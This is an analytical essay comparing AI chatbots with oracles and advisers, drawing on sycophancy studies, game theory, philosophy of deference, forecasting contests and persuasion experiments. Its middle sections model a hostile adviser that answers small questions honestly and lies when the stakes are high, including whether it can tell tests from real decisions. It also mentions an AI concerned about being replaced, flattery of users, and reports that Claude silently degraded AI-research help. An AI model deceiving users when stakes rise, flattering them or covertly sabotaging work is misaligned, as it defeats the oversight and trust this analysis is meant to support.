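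Other users tested DeepSeek by asking it the same question in separate conversations or by comparing its answer with those of other models, and they lost faith when the answers disagreed. This is sensible, since contradictory answers can't all be right. But agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same astrology manuals can agree about a horoscope without any of them being right.

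The Azande tested their poison oracle in a similar way, but with a stricter rule. They gave poison to a second fowl and reversed the condition, so that if death had meant yes the first time, survival meant yes the second time. They accepted the verdict only if the two results agreed. This stopped an anxious client from choosing whichever answer he preferred, but it could not make the oracle informative. If the poison killed half of all fowls at random, half of the verdicts would still pass.

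Some chatbot users change their question slightly and ask again until they get a satisfactory answer. *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this, based on interviews with 22 habitual users in China and 1,842 posts collected from online communities over three weeks. *Divination and Ontologies* (Zeitlyn, 2021) notes that people reformulate their questions in many forms of divination, but a chatbot lets them do so instantly and for free.

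The habit would make even a good source less informative. The adviser described earlier recommends attack in 80% of winnable wars and 30% of unwinnable ones, so one recommendation raises the ruler's estimate of victory from 50% to about 73%. If the adviser forms a fresh opinion each time, and the ruler asks up to three times and stops as soon as he hears "attack", he will hear it in 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% of winnable wars, but also in 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% of unwinnable ones. Hearing "attack" should then raise his estimate only to about 60%, and he will be too confident if he forgets the earlier refusals.

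The readings seem to have affected people's decisions only modestly. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* analyses 1,045 social media posts and interviews with 20 users. Seventeen of those users also rated their confidence about a future matter before and after a new reading, and five of them did not change their rating. The average reported change was 9.53 points on a 100-point scale, but it is unclear whether that average includes the five. The study also had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much people's confidence would have changed if they had simply thought about the question for a while.

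The interviewees more often described changing the timing of a plan than changing the plan itself. One who wanted to resign stayed after the chatbot advised against leaving in 2025, but had already been worried about leaving. Others postponed a competition or suspended an investment. Similarly, Ling and colleagues found that people facing major decisions treated the predictions as supplementary, while those looking for comfort or entertainment accepted them more readily. These findings are some evidence against the fear that people will obey any fluent machine, although the donated chat histories suggest that users may defer more than they realize.

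### Were oracles indifferent to their clients?

Seventeen of the 20 interviewees in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* noticed that the chatbot fitted its answers to their tone and expectations. It complimented them, or mentioned a difficulty and then promised that things would improve. Two expected or welcomed this because it gave them confidence, while two others wanted a more neutral tone. An AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

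Cheng and colleagues treat sycophancy as a difference between chatbots and traditional oracles. They argue that an oracle was indifferent to its clients, so its answer did not depend on what they wanted. This is true of a fairly thrown lot, but much less clear for oracles that relied on human speech or interpretation. According to Herodotus, when the Persians invaded Greece in 480 BC, Athenian envoys received a terrifying answer at Delphi, went back as suppliants to ask for a better one, and got it. A court diviner who read omens in the king's favour was not indifferent to the king either. And if Dodona usually said yes to a marriage, it usually told clients what they hoped to hear, although a fixed habit of saying yes is different from fitting the answer to the client.

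These examples don't show how common flattery was, but they do show that oracles were not always indifferent. Sycophancy is partly an old problem, and the old remedy, which the Athenians applied with their sealed jars, was to keep the interpreter from knowing which answer the client wanted. This is difficult with a chatbot because users tend to reveal their hopes as they explain the problem.

Cheng and colleagues measured one effect of sycophancy by reanalysing a three-week study in which 1,015 Americans talked regularly with a chatbot. The original researchers had instructed some chatbots to affirm users, some to challenge them, and some to do neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The difference is statistically reliable but only about one percentage point, and it isn't specific to flattery,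 since contradiction had the same effect. Perhaps people ask for more verdicts from a chatbot that takes definite positions, whether or not it agrees with them.

Over the three weeks, people using the sycophantic chatbot increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and others, while people using the challenging one increasingly asked it to judge right and wrong. The overall rise was statistically significant only for the sycophantic chatbot. But the balanced group's share also drifted upwards, so the result does not show that flattery affected the trend.

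Earlier experiments that Cheng and colleagues cite suggest more serious effects. Sycophantic AI made people more certain of their views and more extreme in them without their noticing, and made them less willing to apologize after a quarrel. A coin toss may help people more than sycophantic AI does, because it sometimes gives an unwelcome answer. In research on coin tosses, people's feelings about the result reflected the preferences they had stated earlier, so someone who feels disappointed when the coin lands on "stay" may realize that he wants to leave.

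Users' preferences may make the problem worse. Cheng and colleagues trained some models to give fewer verdicts and asked 200 people to compare their answers with ordinary ones. People preferred the ordinary answers at first sight, but chose the less directive ones when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. Training models on immediate approval would therefore tend to make them give more verdicts, even if nobody at the company wanted users to depend on them.

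### Impartiality that nobody can watch

People probably trust AI partly because it seems impartial, which was also one reason they trusted oracles. However, the evidence for AI doesn't clearly separate the effect of seeming impartial from that of seeming knowledgeable or warm. Seeming impartial is a better reason for trust the harder it is to fake.

When a diviner threw lots or dice in public, onlookers could roughly judge whether the result was impartial. They could watch the throw, and a cheat needed loaded dice or quick hands, which somebody might notice. But a person still chose the question and often explained the result. *Interpretive Cultures* (Prock, Epstein and colleagues, 2026), a study of tarot readers who use AI, describes a modern version of this weakness. It reports that many practitioners believe in a card partly because they did not consciously choose it. An AI system then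 interprets the card, using the user's question and sometimes its memory of earlier conversations. This interpretation is not random, but a user could easily assume it is as impartial as the random draw.

The company's choices in training, the preferences of people who rated its answers and the user's own messages can all influence what an ordinary chatbot writes, and a reader can't see these influences in the text. If an answer looks as if nobody's interests shaped it, that is evidence of impartiality only if impartial answers are more likely to look that way than biased ones. This was true of a public throw of the dice, because people could watch it and cheating sometimes left traces. With a trained system, impartial and biased answers are about equally likely to look impartial, since a biased model can write as calmly and fluently as a balanced one. A calm tone therefore shouldn't change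 our estimate of the system's impartiality.

A chatbot is often more impartial than a cousin because it has no stake in a village quarrel, leaving aside whether it might have aims of its own. But we know this from facts about who made the chatbot and why, not from how its answers look. Its impartiality also may not help settle the quarrel. The villagers could agree on a diviner's verdict because they all watched the same throw. If two neighbours each describe their dispute to a sycophantic chatbot in private, each may get a verdict in his own favour.

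The neighbours could learn more by borrowing the Azande's reversed test. Each would describe the dispute again in a new conversation, from the other's point of view, and see whether the chatbot changes sides. If it does, its verdict depends on who is asking, and neither has reason to rely on it.

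## What changes when an adviser is informed and has its own aims?

The reversed test can catch a chatbot that sides with whoever is asking, but not an adviser with its own aims, which could give both neighbours the same false answer. They would then take the agreement as a reason to believe it. If the adviser also knew more than they did, it could choose a falsehood they would struggle to refute. Economists have studied advisers of this kind since the 1980s, and philosophers have argued over when anyone should defer to a source that knows more.

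### Being wrong on purpose

Suppose the ruler wants to know whether he would win a war, and winning and losing are equally likely beforehand. His own judgement is right 60% of the time. An uninformative oracle is right 50% of the time, and an honest, informed adviser 90%. A hostile adviser with the same information reaches the same conclusion as the honest one but reports the opposite, so it is right 10% of the time.

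Except by luck, an adviser can avoid the right answer nine times out of ten only if it knows what the right answer is. A ruler who follows the oracle instead of his own judgement loses 10 percentage points of accuracy, while one who follows the hostile adviser loses 50. An adviser's knowledge therefore increases the harm it can do as well as the help it can give, though people who point out that AI, unlike an oracle, knows a great deal usually mean this as reassurance.

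If the ruler were certain that the adviser was hostile, he could do the opposite of what it recommended and be right 90% of the time. But he doesn't know which kind of adviser he has. If the chance of hostility is *h*, the adviser's answer is right with probability 0.9(1 − *h*) + 0.1*h*, or 0.9 − 0.8*h*. With a 20% chance of hostility, that comes to 74%, which is still better than the ruler's 60%, so he should follow the adviser. The two are equally accurate when the chance of hostility is 37.5%, where 0.9 − 0.8*h* = 0.6.

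| Chance that the adviser is hostile | How often its answer is right | The ruler's best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | Follow it |
| 20% | 74% | Follow it |
| 37.5% | 60% | Follow it or use his own judgement |
| 50% | 50% | Use his own judgement |
| 62.5% | 40% | Use his own judgement or do the opposite |
| 80% | 26% | Do the opposite |

At 50%, the adviser is as useless to the ruler as a coin, although it certainly knows the answer better than he does.

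The break-even point counts every mistake as equally harmful. If there is a 20% chance that the adviser is hostile, the ruler can expect 26 wrong answers in 100, 8 of them honest mistakes and 18 deliberate. Honest mistakes occur on important and trivial questions alike, but a hostile adviser that can choose when to lie can concentrate its lies on the important ones.

### An adviser with a known bias

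Rulers often know roughly what an adviser wants. A general, for example, may always want a larger army than the war needs. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. They looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In every one, the sender in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

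A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose a war could need any number of soldiers from 0 to 10,000, with each number equally likely. The general knows the number and wants 1,000 more than the war needs. If the ruler believed exact figures, a general who knew that the war needed 5,000 would ask for 6,000. The ruler would learn to subtract 1,000, the general would respond by adding 2,000, and soon the ruler could learn nothing from the figures.

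A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the general says "few" if the war needs fewer than 3,000 soldiers and "many" if it needs more, and the ruler sends the middle of the reported range, which is 1,500 or 6,500. If the war needs exactly 3,000, the general wants 4,000, and both numbers are equally far from that. If the war needs fewer than 3,000, "few" gets him closer to what he wants, and if it needs more, "many" does, so he has no reason to lie. With a bias of 1,000, the general can credibly report at most two ranges. A bias of 500 allows three, and a bias of 2,500 or more leaves the ruler with no information. Crawford and Sobel conclude more generally that communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

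A biased adviser can therefore be useful even to a ruler who distrusts him, as long as the ruler knows the direction and rough size of the bias. But if their interests are completely opposed, the adviser's words carry no information in equilibrium. Nor can the ruler rely on doing the opposite of what an enemy says, because an enemy who noticed this would start telling the truth to mislead him.

Chung and Harbaugh conclude from experiments on advice-giving that transparency about an expert's incentives can improve communication but need not make the advice unbiased. A user can at least guess at the commercial interests of the company behind a chatbot. But if the chatbot had acquired an aim in training that nobody chose, the company would have to discover that aim before it could disclose it.

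### An adviser that waits

In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985), the listener doesn't know the adviser's motives and can learn about them only from what the adviser does. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend for a while. It tells the truth when a lie would gain it little, and deceives the listener when the stakes are high enough to be worth losing its reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) say that in such models the adviser typically builds trust first, then destroys it by exploiting it.

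Suppose the ruler will ask ten questions. Deceiving him is worth 1 to an enemy on each of the first nine and 100 on the tenth. If the ruler expects enemies always to lie, a single wrong answer raises his estimate that the adviser is an enemy from 20% to 69%, and he stops listening. An enemy that lied on the first question would gain 1 but lose its chance of gaining 100, so it does better to answer the first nine honestly and lie on the tenth.

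The ruler may think that nine correct answers have shown the adviser to be a friend. They would have done so if enemies always lied, since nine correct answers would then bring the chance of hostility below one in a billion. But an enemy that is waiting answers the small questions exactly as a friend does. Either kind of adviser has a 0.9⁹, or 39%, chance of getting all nine right, so Bayes' rule gives

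(0.2 × 0.39) / (0.2 × 0.39 + 0.8 × 0.39) = 0.2.

The chance that the adviser is hostile is still 20%. Its answer to the tenth question has a 74% chance of being right, not the 90% that its record would suggest.

If the chance that the adviser is hostile is 20%, the ruler should follow it even on the tenth question. If he had started with a 40% chance, he should follow it on the first nine questions, where its answers are right 90% of the time whether or not it is hostile. He should ignore it on the tenth, where its answers are right only 58% of the time. So it can be reasonable to defer to an adviser on small questions but not on a large one, even after a perfect record.

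If the enemy foresees that the ruler will ignore it on the tenth question, it has less reason to behave well on the other nine. In later models of this kind, as Morris (1997) explains, the bad adviser therefore sometimes builds its reputation by telling the truth and sometimes exploits it by lying. A good record is then some evidence of good motives. If an enemy gets small questions right 80% of the time and a friend 90%, nine correct answers reduce the chance of hostility from 20% to about 8%. The strength of this evidence depends on how differently an enemy would have behaved, so even a hundred correct answers are no evidence about motives if an enemy would have given them too.

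The ruler could make the record more revealing by hiding which questions matter. The Athenians kept the Pythia from knowing which jar held which answer. Similarly, an enemy that can't tell a test from a real decision has to either risk being caught lying about something trivial or tell the truth about something important. It is easier to hide the importance of a question about grain prices than of one about an invasion.

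Another natural precaution is to raise the stakes slowly. In the model in *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), stakes rise over time when the potential conflict of interest is large. But the listener in that model privately knows how far the two sides' interests conflict, and the ruler doesn't. For him, starting small works only against an impatient enemy. If an enemy values a gain in the next round at 80% of the same gain now, and one lie will end its influence, it will wait only if the stakes grow by more than 25% a round. If they grow more slowly, it does better to lie early, when it can do little damage. An enemy that doesn't mind waiting will wait for as long as the stakes keep growing.

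Suspicion can also make a good adviser lie. Morris imagines an adviser who cares only about the listener's welfare but worries about being mistaken for a biased one. His example is a social scientist who is not racist but whose honest recommendation on one issue matches that of many racists. If she gives it, the policy maker will trust her less on everything else, so she may conceal her view for the policy maker's own good. Similarly, the ruler's loyal adviser might hesitate to recommend a raid that would succeed, for fear of looking like the warmongers. Morris finds that if the decision matters enough, there is an equilibrium in which the good adviser always tells the truth, but if it matters too little, nobody's advice conveys anything. A ruler who tests advisers on minor decisions may therefore learn little about the loyal ones either.

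An adviser's honesty on small matters can be no guide to its honesty on large ones, even if it has no long-term plan to build a reputation. A neighbouring state's ambassador may tell the ruler the truth about the weather, the harvest and the price of horses because he has no reason to lie about them. That is no evidence that he will be honest about his own king's army. An AI adviser that cared about only one thing, such as whether its user replaced it with another system, might likewise be truthful about everything else.

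### The case for deferring

Some philosophers think when a source is clearly better informed, the ruler shouldn't weigh its answer against his own reasons. Linda Zagzebski's Preemption Thesis is that a person who learns what an authority believes should adopt that belief and let it replace all his previous reasons on the question. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) notes that she adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority.

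The main argument for deferring is the adviser's track record. Suppose the honest adviser is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the ruler's. They will disagree on 42% of questions, and the adviser will be right in 86% of those disagreements. If the ruler overrules it in half of them, he may feel that he is using his judgement, but his accuracy will fall on average from the 90% he would get by always deferring to 75%.

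The argument shows that the ruler should act on the adviser's answer, but not that he should discard his own reasons. Suppose again that the adviser has a 20% chance of being hostile. If the ruler independently reaches the same answer, the chance that it is right rises from 74% to 81%. If he reaches the opposite one, the chance that the adviser is right falls to 65%, and the chance that the adviser is hostile rises to 26%. In both cases the adviser's answer is more likely to be right than wrong. But a ruler who will attack only if he is at least 75% sure of winning needs his own reasons to tell the cases apart, because he should attack when he and the adviser both expect victory and hold back when only the adviser does.

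Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, objects to preemption on different grounds. Someone may already believe what the authority believes, perhaps for the same reasons. Under preemption, he would have to replace those reasons with the fact that the authority agrees with him. A student who could prove a theorem would then believe it only because her professor did, which seems worse than believing it because of the proof.

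In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange asks whether preemption suits AI any better. He grants that some AI systems might count as authorities, because they are more accurate than human experts in narrow fields and don't get tired. But he thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI. A system with an impressive record can seem infallible, and users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. A doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis has neither her own reasons nor the system's to rely on.

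Lange therefore proposes that an AI system's answer should be one reason among others. In his detailed rule, the user defers by default but withholds deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

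He concludes that few current systems easily meet the standard for authority, although some medical imaging systems come close.

Other writers deny that AI systems can be authorities. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that accurate predictions don't amount to genuine expertise. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, responds to Rico Hauswald, who wants to revise the standard view of authority to make room for language models. A ruler choosing between two answers can mostly ignore what to call their source. It matters more to him whether anyone can punish the source for lying, because the threat of punishment gives it a reason not to lie. A king could imprison a treacherous minister as well as stop listening to him. In the ten-question example, the enemy's only punishment for deception is the loss of its influence, which does it no harm once it has won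 the tenth question.

### Competence without goodwill

The track-record argument treats an authority much like a very good thermometer. Lackey (2021), in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, objects that an expert can use his authority as cover for abuse. Her main example is Larry Nassar, a doctor for the United States women's gymnastics team who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women. Nassar had real medical knowledge and presented the assaults as treatment. A patient might have had her own reasons to think something was wrong. If his expert opinion had replaced all of them, she would have discarded the evidence that could have exposed him.

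Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, argues that Nassar was a genuine expert but not a genuine authority for the patients he deceived. On his account, an authority must be able to help people find out what they want to know (competence) and must reliably use that ability to help them (performance). Jäger distinguishes Nassar from quacks, who wrongly believe themselves competent, and from charlatans, who pretend to have competence they don't believe they have.

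This is a sensible definition, but it is hard to apply before the harm occurs. An enemy that tells the truth on nine questions out of ten seems very reliable. Jäger could answer that the required reliability rises with the stakes, and that someone can be an authority on one subject without being one on another. The ruler would then need to know how the adviser performs on high-stakes questions, and he has no record of that until it has answered some.

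Lange's four exceptions have the same gap. When the waiting enemy answers the tenth question, it is working in a field where it has proved itself, and its record shows no bias or recurring errors. Under the rule, the ruler should then defer unless another good source disagrees or he knows something the adviser missed. Disagreement from another source offers the most protection, as long as that source doesn't share the adviser's aims. Lange also considers it an advantage of AI systems that they operate without social or economic pressures. But the companies that train them do face such pressures, and a system free of them could still have acquired an aim in training.

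Another possible safeguard is common sense. *Preemptive Authority*, a paper on outrageous judgements by experts, describes a widely shared intuition that if a trusted expert says something obviously false, we have an excellent reason to dispute her authority on the matter. That would protect the ruler from a confused adviser, but an informed enemy knows which answers would sound outrageous to the ruler and can choose a plausible one instead.

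Some philosophers would say that the ruler has confused trust with reliance. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one view on which trusting a person means depending on his goodwill, so someone who depends on a selfish man to act selfishly doesn't trust him. Katherine Hawley thought instead that trust requires a commitment by the trusted person, whatever his motives. On either view, accuracy isn't enough for trust. A ruler who reverses a known enemy's answers relies on that enemy without trusting him.

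### Where the models might not fit

An enemy that waits for a large question before lying needs a stable aim and must be able to tell large questions from small ones and foresee how the ruler will react to a lie. It doesn't need to remember earlier conversations, because a fixed tendency to answer honestly unless the stakes are high would produce the same behaviour. A system that misleads people through carelessness or flattery lacks these abilities, so its faults should appear in small answers as well as large ones. A record of small answers would therefore be better evidence about such a system than about an enemy that waits.

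Human advisers may also be less ruthless than they are in the models. Most of Chung and Harbaugh's subjects were somewhat reluctant to lie. That may make human advisers' small deceptions less common, but nobody can assume that an AI system has the same reluctance just because it writes like a person.

These models also assume a lot about the listener. He knows how an enemy would behave and how likely he is to be facing one, and he updates his estimates correctly. He can still lose on a particular decision, but nobody can fool him on average. Real people can be fooled repeatedly, which fits the theory poorly, and Crawford returned to the problem decades later in a lecture on deception and gullibility, *Deceived while Rational?* (2019). A real ruler would probably trust an adviser more after nine correct answers than Bayes' rule justifies, especially if he had never considered that an enemy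 might give correct answers too.

The ruler would also need a basis for the 20%. For a human adviser, he could start with how often ministers had betrayed earlier kings, and then ask about this minister's family, debts and friends. There is no comparable history of AI advisers, and he couldn't get the number from a clean record on small questions. He would need evidence about how the system behaves when it has something to gain by deceiving him.

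## Do today's AI advisers know more than their users, and do they have aims?

It is hard to find out whether an adviser would lie if it had something to gain, but anyone can test what it knows about the future by scoring its forecasts once the events have happened. Some of the best public evidence about what AI advisers know therefore comes from forecasting contests. Entrants have to put a probability on each event in advance, which rules out conditional promises like Apollo's to the Spartans that they would win if they fought with all their strength. The AI entrants, or bots, are mostly language models with added software that searches for news, makes several forecasts and combines them.

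### Bots against human forecasters

On 5 September 2026, a bot won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup, held on a website where people forecast public events, had hundreds of entrants. Bots also took second and fifth place, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

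The best human forecasters may not have entered the cup, so it doesn't show that bots beat them. Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of top bots and a team of professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score for six seasons. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

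| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93% of the time (p = 0.935), so that result doesn't show which team is better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also matters a good deal, since the ten best almost matched the professionals but a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

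A separate test, ForecastBench, compares bots with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and similar sites. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how well they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

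Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that bots have matched superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely revised their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers. The bots may also be copying market prices. GPT-4.5, an earlier model, made forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the testers had shown it.

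In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) looked at all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. None had clearly beaten the market price it received, and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest, so the objection about copying does not favor human forecasters over bots.

Whether a bot copies the market affects how much a ruler can learn from it. If its forecast depends on events only through the market price, then by the data-processing inequality it can't give him more information about those events than the price does. The forecast may still be useful to a ruler who hasn't looked at the market. But there is no market in whether his own general will change sides, so a bot that relies on copying would have no price to copy.

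The median member of the public is also a better comparison for most users than superforecasters are. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, reports that the median member of the public once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025 as AI systems moved ahead. Bots have improved considerably since then. A good AI system probably forecasts public events over the next few months better than most of the people who consult it.

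Much of this advantage comes from reading. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a human forecaster who works with the forecasting company Preseen describes how its bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which removing a system's access to search made its Brier score 3.6 times as large. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a larger score is worse. A ruler who asks a chatbot that can't search should therefore not expect forecasts as good as those in these contests.

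According to the review, most of the earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters are doubtful because they relied on questions whose answers were already known. A model may have seen the answer in its training text or in a search result, and asking it to pretend it doesn't know the answer doesn't work well. The contests avoid this problem by using questions about events that haven't happened yet.

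### From forecasts to advice

Most questions in forecasting contests are about what will happen, but a ruler usually wants to know what would happen if he did something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like these than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI is still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

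Even an accurate answer to a conditional question can mislead someone who uses it to make a decision. Suppose the neighbour's army is equally likely to be weak or strong, and an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a weak army and 30% of the time against a strong one. Most rulers send scouts first, so four attacks in five are on weak armies. A bot that has studied past wars could correctly say that a ruler who attacks wins with probability

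0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%.

The figure is this high partly because rulers tend to attack after their scouts have found a weakness. A ruler who has no scouts, and attacks because of the forecast, would win with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%.

He needs a causal forecast, which says what his decision would change. Such forecasts are hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on to see what it caused. Failure in the game would be a useful warning, though success there wouldn't guarantee success in foreign policy.

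Long-range forecasts are another gap. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, while a war or an alliance can have effects for decades. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead. Good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

Forecasts about AI itself have been poor, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that the model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. These errors may share one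 cause, which would make them weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors. Still, a leader who asks an AI how fast AI will advance is asking about a subject that both human and AI forecasters have a bad record of predicting.

There is less evidence about economic policy. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test of an AI system that forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before a cut in September 2025, superforecasters were 100% confident that it was coming, while the AI's estimate fell below 90% at one point. This is only one forecast, and the superforecasters' own company chose it. But the test suggests a limitation, since a forecaster that follows the market can't warn a finance minister when the market is wrong.

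The forecaster who works with Preseen also says that bots are sometimes too confident, sometimes misapply probability, and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters make. He points out that people have the same faults, and he now thinks judgement matters less than he used to think, because a bot can replace some of it with detailed analysis. Newer models may not remove these weaknesses all at once. In *AI #197*, thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra, then the latest frontier model, more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, though this is one reviewer's impression.

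Mantic, an AI forecasting startup, has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Records that would show whether such advice deserves weight are only starting to accumulate. For example, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts and explanations from three AI companies alongside those of human experts, so readers can compare them once the outcomes are known.

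A ruler also has information that no bot can find by searching, such as a private promise from an ally, which is a reason to combine his knowledge with the bot's instead of deferring to it. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions an experiment in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, improved 991 people's forecasting accuracy by 24–28%. But before overruling a bot, the ruler would need to know that today's bots forecast better with people's help, which the experiment doesn't show.

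### Persuasive is not the same as right

An adviser can change a ruler's mind without knowing more than he does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

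| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The human debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win a £1,000 prize. The researchers coached 43 of the 56 by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The researchers estimated that none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was as persuasive as the AI.

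The AI won mainly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

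People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less so. A ruler who finds an AI's case convincing has therefore learned very little about whether it is true.

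In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, although a £1 bonus is a small stake.

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after they had discussed a policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This is reassuring about elections that are months away, but less so about a ruler who signs an order the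 same afternoon he consults an AI, when the effect is strongest.

The people in these experiments were strangers in online surveys, and most rulers have officials who can argue back. But a persuasive adviser can still undermine one of a ruler's best checks, which is to compare the advice with a view he formed independently. Disagreement between the two is a reason to be more cautious. If he listens to the adviser first, his view is no longer independent, and their agreement is much weaker evidence that the advice is right. He could protect himself by writing down his estimate before he asks.

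The researchers told the AI which side to argue, so their experiments measure how well it can persuade. They provide no evidence that an AI would choose to persuade people for its own ends.

### Aims that somebody chose

A company can give an AI adviser an aim through training or its standing instructions, which xAI has changed more than once for its chatbot Grok. Such an aim belongs to the developer, but users may still object to it, especially if nobody has told them about it.

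A dispute in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whose aim an AI adviser is serving. Startup founder Pietro Schirano complained that Claude models tried to sabotage his work at every stage when he used them for AI research. Other users complained about a range of tasks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, denied training it to sabotage anybody's work. But *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the original version of Anthropic's Fable 5 model contained undisclosed safeguards affecting research, which the company says it removed in June.

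El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos* instead describes the problem in the early Fable 5 as an error that made answers about AI research worse. The difference matters because a safeguard, unlike an error, is the company's choice. Either would have affected users similarly. A ruler who knows that his general always wants a larger army can allow for it, but a researcher who didn't know that a model gave worse answers on one subject couldn't do the same. Anthropic told El Observador that it also limited a later version's ability to do AI research, but that a limit on ability isn't silent sabotage.

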